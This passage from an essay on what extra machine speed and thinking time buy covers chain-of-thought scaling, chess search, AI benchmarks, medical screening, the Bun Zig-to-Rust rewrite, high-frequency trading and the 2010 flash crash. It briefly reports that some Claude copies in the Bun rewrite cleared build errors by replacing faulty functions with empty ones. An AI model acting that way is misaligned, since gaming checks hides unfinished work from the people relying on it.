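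1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

With five junctions, a single attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so it would take about 1,800 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. With ten junctions, it would take 1.8 million. The length of a full search, however, grows only in proportion to the number of junctions. When the researchers gave the search-trained model a fixed total number of tokens, one long chain always did better than several short ones.

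They also retrained one of the direct-route models on its own successful answers. After four rounds, the share of routes it found on mazes with three junctions rose from 21% to 92%. Nobody had shown it any long chains, but its own chains grew longer because some of its successes came from accidentally backtracking out of a wrong turn.

Three ready-made models with 32 billion weights, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern on a smaller maze. Without a chain of thought, they did about as well as guessing. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better, partly because they used many tokens to describe their approach. Voting helped only beyond that point. But once chains were long enough, extra attempts helped more than extra length. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose these mazes to highlight the value of long chains, and they warn that the best mix may differ for other tasks.

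Results on other tasks partly agree. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on carrying out long series of steps. Having a model answer several times without a chain of thought and taking the most common answer helped only slightly, far less than one chain of thought that used the same total number of tokens. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck made the same kind of comparison on mathematics problems. This kind of voting was almost always worse than a longer chain of thought with the same number of tokens, but it still raised some models' scores by more than 10%.

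Other experiments suggest that chains can be longer than they need to be. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) describes a method that starts several chains at once, stops when the first few have finished, and takes a vote among those. It was more accurate than an ordinary vote at the same cost. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found only limited gains from longer chains and proposes giving each answer a score:

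score = c / log l

This method scores each answer by dividing the number of chains that reach it by the logarithm of their length. If six chains of 10,000 tokens give one answer and five chains of 1,000 tokens give another, the second answer scores higher, 1.67 against 1.5 with base-10 logarithms. In tests with 16 attempts per question, the method clearly beat an ordinary vote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

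These findings are compatible with the maze results. Both methods compare long and short chains written for the same question, and the longer ones may contain more mistaken steps. The findings don't show that a model could answer a hard question with chains too short for the necessary steps. Voting works when each attempt has a fair chance of being right and the mistakes differ, but it cannot supply steps that every attempt leaves out. All these experiments used open models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gains may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

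Comparing the methods at an equal number of tokens also leaves out the waiting time. At 750 tokens a second, one chain of 10,000 tokens takes 13 seconds, while ten chains of 1,000 tokens can finish in 1.3 seconds if they run side by side. The long chain also takes more computation per token, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Someone in a hurry may therefore prefer short chains even when a long one would be somewhat more accurate.

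### A hundred steps in half a second

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made an earlier version of Bostrom's point that the brain can fit only about a hundred sequential operations into a quick task. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* explains that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row.

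A model can complete far more steps in half a second. The table assumes 5 milliseconds per neural step and a model with 100 layers. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of layers in GPT-5.6 Sol, but its standard and fastest versions run at about 54 and 750 tokens a second.

| | Steps per second | Steps in half a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, one neuron to the next | 200 | 100 |
| Brain, between distant regions | 40 | 20 |
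| Model at 54 tokens a second | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| Model at 750 tokens a second | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| Processor, one operation per 2 GHz cycle | 2 billion | 1 billion |

By this count, the faster model completes 375 times as many steps per second as a chain of neurons. Each of its layers takes 13 microseconds, so it runs through a hundred of them in 1.3 milliseconds, while the brain takes half a second for a hundred neural steps. Adding neurons or people cannot make up the difference on a task that requires a long chain of steps.

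We can't conclude from this comparison that the model thinks 375 times as fast, because a layer and a neuron do different things. A layer step involves many operations in sequence. Adding up 8,000 products in pairs, for example, takes 13 rounds, and each layer does several such sums one after another. A neuron also combines thousands of signals before it fires. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the steps are correct or whether a task needs that many.

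The gap is probably much smaller for deliberate reasoning. If a person takes a second to get from one intermediate result to the next and a model writes 25 tokens for the same step, the fast version of the model completes 30 steps a second and the standard version about two.

Rule 110 is a fairer test, because people and models have to produce the same cells. One person working out a cell per second without a break would need almost six days to reach row 1,000. A thousand people, each updating one cell once a second, would finish in 17 minutes, and a million people would be no faster. A model that writes one token per cell at 750 tokens a second would take 11 minutes if it made no mistakes. That is only a little faster than the thousand people, because the model writes the cells in each row one at a time, even though they don't depend on each other. An ordinary program would finish in a few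 milliseconds on a single processor, so a model with access to a computer would do best to write that program.

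## What more thinking time buys

A faster machine can finish the same work sooner or do more work in the same time. A chess program can examine more moves, and a language model can try a second approach, check its working or revise a draft. How much the answers improve depends on the task and on how much thinking the system has already done.

### A 14-fold speed-up

In many tests, the score rises by roughly the same amount each time the thinking time doubles:

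S = S₀ + b × log₂ k

S₀ is the score at normal speed, b is the gain in score per doubling of thinking, and k is how many times as much thinking fits into the time available. The fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard one. A factor of 14 is 3.8 doublings, so that much extra speed raises the score by 3.8 times b.

Suppose both versions have one minute per question, the standard one gets 40% right, and b is 5 points per doubling of tokens. In that minute the standard version writes about 3,200 tokens and the fast one about 45,000, so the fast one should get 59% right.

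The gain shrinks if returns diminish. If each doubling adds only 70% as much as the one before, the first three add 5, 3.5 and 2.5 points, and the last 0.8 of a doubling adds 1.4. The fast version then scores 52%. Even infinite speed would raise its score no higher than 57%, because all the doublings together would add less than 17 points.

Waiting also reduces the gain. On realistic office jobs, the fast version finished only 5.6 times as quickly as the standard one. That speedup is 2.5 doublings, or 12 points if b stays at 5.

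The standard version could also reach 59% with 14 minutes per question. Extra speed therefore raises the score only when there is a deadline or nobody is willing to wait.

### Search time in games

Games are a good place to measure b, because a program can play thousands of matches against a copy of itself that has half as much time. The *Elo* system turns the results into ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

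1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Each version of Obscuro played 10,000 games against a version with half its thinking time. The last column converts the scores into Elo points.

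| Time per move | Score against half the time | Gain in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

A 14-fold speed-up would add about 160 points for a version that starts with a sixteenth of a second per move, but only about 113 for one that starts with a quarter of a second.

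Ordinary chess shows a similar decline. *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the chess program Stockfish, includes games in which each side had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Having eight times as much time added about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. In games six times as long, the same eightfold increase added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Running eight processor threads in parallel for the normal time added 179 points in the longer games, so extra processors gave most of the benefit of extra time there.

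Better software can also substitute for thinking time. In the longer games, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17, released three years later, to play equally well.

Part of the decline comes from chess itself, because strong programs draw most of their games from balanced positions, which hides differences in strength. Given eight times its normal thinking time against Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 gained 118 points in openings that favour one side, but only 64 in more balanced ones.

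*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* estimates that Stockfish can beat a top human player by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move, which takes a modern PC a fraction of a second. Each further doubling of positions examined adds less playing strength, until the gain is almost zero.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested how much search improves a neural network's chess play. The program was rated 1,658 when it took its moves straight from the network, and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move, which took just under five seconds. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000, so ten times as much search didn't make up for using the weaker network.

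### Fast and slow human chess

People also play worse when they have less time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) reports preliminary ratings of human players based on strong chess programs' evaluations of their moves. With 25 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, about a quarter of the standard time, quality fell by 200 to 210 points on average. That is about 100 points per doubling of time, within the range for Stockfish. With 15 minutes instead of 25, the drop from standard time was 280 to 290 points. The two figures come from different events, but they suggest that people, like programs, lose most from a cut when they have little time to begin with.

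Moves made with more thinking time are not always rated higher. In the fast games that decided the 2018 world chess championship, Magnus Carlsen's moves earned a rating of 2,945, higher than in his slow games of the same match. However, the margin of error was 190 points, and an opponent who plays badly can make a winner's moves look better than they are.

Good chess players owe much of their strength to fast recognition. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* analysed tournaments where each player had five minutes per game, less than 5% of the usual time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, so the ranking of players stayed similar, though this figure doesn't measure how well they played. Knowledge also seems to make time more useful. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that in three-minute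 online games, extra time on the clock was associated with a larger relative drop in blunders for higher-rated players than for lower-rated ones.

### Exchanging training for search

A program can also improve through training before the game starts. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using AlphaZero. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. More search could make up for less training only up to a point, because the gains from search levelled off for each network.

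Jones also found that a network with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the games. He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out that a simple lottery gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one has a two-thirds chance, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. With ten draws against one, the odds are ten to one, which corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

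### Longer reasoning in language models

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a similar trade-off in language models. They let a small model revise its answers, or write several and have a second model pick the best. On questions the small model already answered correctly some of the time, it could beat a model 14 times as large that used the same total computation. On the hardest questions, using a larger model worked better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time.

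In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write long chains of thought, which let it work through more dependent steps than a single pass allows. It solved 74% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 83%, an average gain of only 1.5 points for each of the six doublings in the number of answers.

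By 2026, researchers were giving models millions of tokens per task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found large gains on several kinds of work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* names the tests behind some of the figures.

| Task | Token budget | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | up to 5 million | about 22% |
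| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 to 10 million | about 25% |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | 10 to 100 million | up to 59% |

In AISI's collection of shorter cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. This matches the formula with a constant b, but it means each equal gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. If one doubling adds 5 percentage points, gaining another 20 takes 16 times as many tokens.

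The choice of model also makes a large difference in the simulated attacks. In one attack with 32 steps, AISI found that GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. This improvement is far larger than the gain from giving any one model ten times as many tokens. However, the budgets count all the tokens a model uses, so they translate only loosely into time.

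*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares working longer on one solution with the lottery that Jones described. In that lottery, a system that keeps the best of ten independent attempts gains 400 Elo points over a system that makes one. An agent that keeps working on the same solution should do better, because it can build on what it has learned. Four agent systems did at first, but as their token budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million, their gains slowed and eventually fell below those of independent attempts. Past that point, an agent does better with the same number of tokens if it starts afresh several times than if it continues.

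Whether one long run beats several shorter ones depends on the model and the task. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on speeding up the software that runs AI models, and compared one long run with two or four shorter ones that used the same total chip hours. The long run did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. GPT-6 Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. The time limit also affected which model came first, since on three tasks the leader halfway through the budget was not the eventual winner.

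### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

A stricter test uses questions nobody has answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, picked 68 he considered difficult and interesting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

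In the original test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five over all attempts, including less systematic ones with larger budgets. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 it spent on the original test.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
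| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

A single attempt at problem 548 or 571 could easily have missed the solution Astra found. But Astra made a total of 172 attempts at 56 other problems, most of the list, and solved none. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time.

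A spending limit, not a time limit, stopped Astra in the original test. A faster Astra at the same price would have solved the same two problems sooner. If the extra speed had doubled the price, the two solutions would have cost $436 and $494, both over the $300 limit.

AI could solve some of the other problems. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. An unreleased model wrote those proofs, so they may be stronger evidence for the value of a better model than for the value of more thinking time.

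### When longer thinking makes answers worse

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* found that chess players blunder more often on moves they spend longer on. This is probably because players think longer when a position is hard or they don't know what to do, rather than because the extra thinking causes blunders. Similarly, a language model may write more on questions it is likely to get wrong, so a link between long answers and mistakes is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes. A better experiment is to give a model the same questions with different amounts of reasoning.

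*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models of 32 billion weights on 60 AIME problems, using different token budgets. With 500 tokens per problem, the models got 28.2% and 24.8% right. Accuracy rose until about 12,000 tokens, then fell as the budget grew to 16,000. Each problem counts for 1.7 percentage points, so this test alone can't show exactly where accuracy peaks.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers designed tasks to produce one. In one task, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model must count the fruits. The answer is two, but the question includes an irrelevant 61% probability about their varieties. Some models became more likely to use the probability in their answer when they reasoned for longer. The results show that overthinking happens, but not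 how common it is in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen to provoke it.

Training can help when longer reasoning makes a model less accurate. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound was at first much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, it reached 77.1% accuracy with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

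Extra tokens also have to contain useful work to improve accuracy. *Think Fast* (2026) gave models filler tokens before they answered, which allowed more computation without any written reasoning. This had a negligible effect on accuracy in the vast majority of cases.

Missing knowledge is a harder limit. With unlimited time, a chess program could find the best move from the rules alone. A model that has never seen the birthplace of a little-known poet can list plausible towns, but it can't check them by reasoning. A vote among a thousand attempts will pick the most plausible town, whether or not it is right.

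In 2025, James Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng tested whether more thinking time helps reasoning models answer factual questions without looking anything up. It did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often led to more invented answers. When models invented fewer answers after longer thinking, it was often because they gave no answer instead. A model with a search engine can use the extra time to find a fact that is available online.

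A model may also lack the skill to solve a problem even when it has all the facts. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose with computation per question and then levelled off, sooner on easy mathematics than on hard. It concludes that more computation cannot enable a model to solve problems that are too complex for it. The evidence is indirect because each point on the paper's curves is a different model, not the same model given more time.

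### People and models on the same clock

A model that writes quickly has a head start over a person under the same deadline, but the person may overtake it later if extra time helps people more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found this pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in AI research engineering. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

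With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they made less progress with each additional hour. In the formula, they had a higher S₀ and a smaller b.

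Programming competitions in 2025 gave mixed results. In July, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour AtCoder final, in which contestants kept improving their solutions to a single optimisation problem, and an OpenAI system came second. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems under the five-hour limit of the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. The models and the teams had the same amount of time but different resources, because an ICPC team has three people and one computer.

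Anthropic reported a similar crossover in January 2026 on a test for job applicants. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the strongest applicants within the time limit, but people could still do better with unlimited time. These results all predate the leading models of late 2026. People may now need much more time to overtake the models, and on some tasks they may no longer overtake them at all.

### What a time horizon measures

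METR is also known for its *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people two hours. The model itself might need ten minutes or run all night, so the time horizon doesn't compare people and models given equal time.

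*Think Fast* measured horizons for models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The best models reached just over 3 minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly every year. A model can write such a short answer in about a second, so the 3 minutes refers only to how long people need for the same questions.

When models do write out their reasoning, the amount they need seems to grow faster than the time people take. The 3-minute problems correspond to about 1,500 reasoning tokens from o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The trend in *Think Fast* suggests that problems that take people ten times as long would need about 15 times as many tokens.

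A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens the testers let it use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons in cybersecurity. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because it has too few tasks long enough to make them fail.

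## Tasks decided by volume or by deadline

More thinking time does not always produce better answers, but a machine's speed can be useful even if its judgement is no better than a person's. Some work consists of so many ordinary judgements that people never finish it, or never start. Other work is worthless if it is finished late.

### More than anyone can read

A *systematic review* gathers every study on a medical question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Researchers search databases and screen the citations they find, which may number in the thousands, for studies that belong in the review. They then copy out each study's results and judge how likely it is to be biased. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), a review usually takes more than 16 months and costs more than $100,000.

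The same project built otto-SR, which gives these tasks to language models. The team tested it against graduate-level researchers on reviews that others had already published:

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping studies that belong | 32,357 citations | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting studies that don't | the same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Copying out data correctly | 4,495 data points | 93.1% | 79.7% |

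Its judgements of bias agreed closely with the human reference on two of three standard checklists (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on the third (0.74).

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update a whole issue of systematic reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher in the field. The work covered 12 reviews and 146,276 citations. On the project's web page, the team claims that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of research in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that, with the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

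The two days probably cover only the machine's part. Two people also reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of the citations, as it did in the first test, people would have to reject about 3,000 citations to find the 114 good ones. At five minutes per citation for each of two people, that would take about 500 hours, or three months of one person's working time, which is still far less than 12 years.

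These results warrant caution because the first test treated the original reviews' decisions as correct, although the Cochrane reviews turned out to have missed many studies. The models may also have seen some of the published reviews in training. Outsiders can't easily check, because the team had not released otto-SR as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Pan, Zhang and colleagues, who set out to assess how researchers test language models on systematic reviews, call the rigour and transparency of such tests unclear.

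Breast cancer screening has stronger evidence, from a randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026).

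*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises the earlier results, in which the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading by radiologists and had 29% more cancers detected. If double reading means two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12, so about one woman in eight still had two readers. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the saving came from dropping most of the second readings. Checking the AI therefore still took more than half as much reading as before.

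A screening method that finds more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some of those cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a small margin.

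The 12% reduction Kohli describes amounts to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance alone often produces. The evidence for better detection at screening is firmer. According to epocrates, double reading caught 73.8% of the cancers and AI-supported reading caught significantly more. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women.

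### A million lines of code

Some jobs are so large that nobody would start them by hand. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and bundles it for websites, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release unneeded memory themselves. Mistakes in this caused crashes and leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes, but Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the code. They could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time, so the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig.

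*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times. The models would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that the same work would have taken three engineers a year, which puts the cost at $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work replaced. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of its models before release.

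The speed came mainly from using many copies. Together, the 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days, an average of 726 a second, but only about 11 a second each. A single copy writing nonstop at 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, would have needed 148 days. The copies also read more than 100 tokens for every one they wrote, mostly from caches.

The work was easy to divide because Bun had 1,448 Zig files and the copies could translate most of them independently. Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

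The copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. They produced most of the translation in about two days, but Sumner writes that none of it worked yet. About 16,000 errors had to be fixed before the program would build. Some copies got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Most of the remaining eight or so days went to repairs and testing.

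Sumner compared samples of the new code with the old, but the final change added about a million lines, and reading them all at two seconds per line would have taken about 70 eight-hour days. He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks on some systems. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version the same way they had checked the Zig one. He merged the Rust version only after it passed all the tests on six platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

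The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One copy had put in a temporary number that nobody replaced, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs.

Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version was in wide use by finding traces of it in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer. Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, wrote a critical reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalls that when Sumner took up Zig about five years earlier, Sumner moved fast and tackled problems he was not yet equipped to solve. Kelley considers the engineering mediocre, but he says Sumner learned a great deal and had a healthy attitude for a beginner. Kelley has a stake in the matter,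 since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig.

This job suited machines unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do, and years of earlier work had produced the tests. A team that asked 64 copies to write a new program of the same size would get the code just as quickly, but would have to work out for itself whether the code was right.

### Races that last ten microseconds

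Finishing in 11 days instead of 12 would have made little difference to Bun, but on a stock exchange, a trader whose order arrives a few millionths of a second late can miss the trade entirely.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so whoever is first gets the penny. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. Ordinary market records don't show such a race, because they leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the exchange's record of every message, including the failed attempts.

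*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* found about one race between trading firms per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. The most common length of a race was 5 to 10 microseconds, and races made up about 20% of all trading volume. Light travels 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so a firm with its computers across the city would lose even with a perfect connection. Trading firms therefore rent space beside the exchange's computers, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes. Language models are far too slow to compete, because a model running at 750 tokens a second needs more than 1,300 microseconds to write one token.

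A firm wins by being faster than its rivals, however fast it is in absolute terms. Imagine two equally fast firms that share £10 million a year from these races. A new data link costs £3 million a year and wins every race against a firm without one. The table gives yearly profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first:

| | B keeps the old link | B buys the new link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the old link | 5 and 5 | 0 and 7 |
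| A buys the new link | 7 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by buying the link, and the same is true for B. If both buy it, each earns £2 million instead of £5 million, and they win the same share of races as before. Neither can then return to the old link alone without losing everything. If a still faster link became available next year, they would face the same choice again.

Real races are less even. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses, and a firm that stays ahead can make money. But this money comes from other people's trades. Firms that offer to buy and sell expect to lose some races, so they charge everyone a little more. The researchers put this extra charge at about 0.5 *basis points*, or 0.005% of the amount traded, which is 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. They estimate that eliminating the races would cut the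 cost of trading with these firms by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

An exchange could remove most of the advantage of speed by collecting orders for a tenth of a second and matching them all in one auction, a design that Budish has long proposed. A firm with a lead of 10 microseconds would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. The delay would barely affect investors, since hardly any need to trade within a tenth of a second.

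Other deadlines involve no competitor. If a company's website fails, repairing it ten minutes sooner helps the company and its customers, however quickly other companies repair theirs. OpenAI lists this among its own uses for Ultrafast, the fast service for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an alert goes off, its engineers have the model read system logs and colleagues' messages, suggest what to check next, and help prepare or test a repair. The engineers still decide what to do and whether to install the repair. This account comes from OpenAI's product announcement, which gave no figures on how much shorter its outages had become.

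### Acting faster than people can react

During an outage, OpenAI's engineers can keep the final decision because they usually have minutes to make it, but nobody can approve each action when a machine acts in microseconds.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the problem long before computers traded shares. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it finishes before they understand what it is doing. If a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

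Wiener distinguished between being able to stop a machine and knowing when to stop it. He compared an operator who has only the first to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because they send back no signal of where his limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier.

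A simple formula expresses the point:

harm before the stop = harm per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If people take as long as before to notice, decide and act, a machine that works a thousand times as fast does a thousand times as much harm before they stop it.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and then rose again almost as quickly. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the official account of this "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the fall to an already nervous market and one very large order. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

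High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. They traded much as they had on the days before, but their reselling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

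At that moment the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that just before the pause the price had dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. At that rate, a person who needed two seconds to notice and press a button would have let through another 4,400 contracts, four times as many as there were buyers for.

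People still have a few ways to keep control despite Wiener's difficulty, and the crash involved several of them. The fund could have set a minimum selling price in its program beforehand. The exchange had set a limit of its own, and its computers paused trading without anyone having to understand the cause, but only in the E-mini. In the shares themselves, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which was possible because a trade is an entry in a record, but many other actions are harder to undo.

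Limits set in advance protect only against dangers that someone foresaw. Two minutes after Sumner set his copies of Claude to work on all the files, they began to interfere with one another's unfinished changes, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, some of Bun's tests threatened to overload the computer. Sumner says a polite request was not enough, so he had the operating system cap the tests' use of memory and processor time. The computer then ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

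After the flash crash, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. Schapiro (2010), who headed the SEC, told the Senate that the agency was working with the exchanges on limiting how far a share's price could move before trading paused. The first version paused trading in a share when its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with a system that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices.

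The right length for a trading pause depends on who needs the time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event. Five seconds gave trading programs plenty of time to send new orders, but an average adult can read only about 20 words in that time.

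## The argument that human thought is the bottleneck

People are too slow to supervise trading programs from moment to moment. Some writers make the much larger claim that science, engineering and medicine advance only as fast as people can think, and that machines that think faster would therefore speed up all of them. The claim is more than 60 years old, and its supporters have meant different things by it.

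### From Licklider to Amodei

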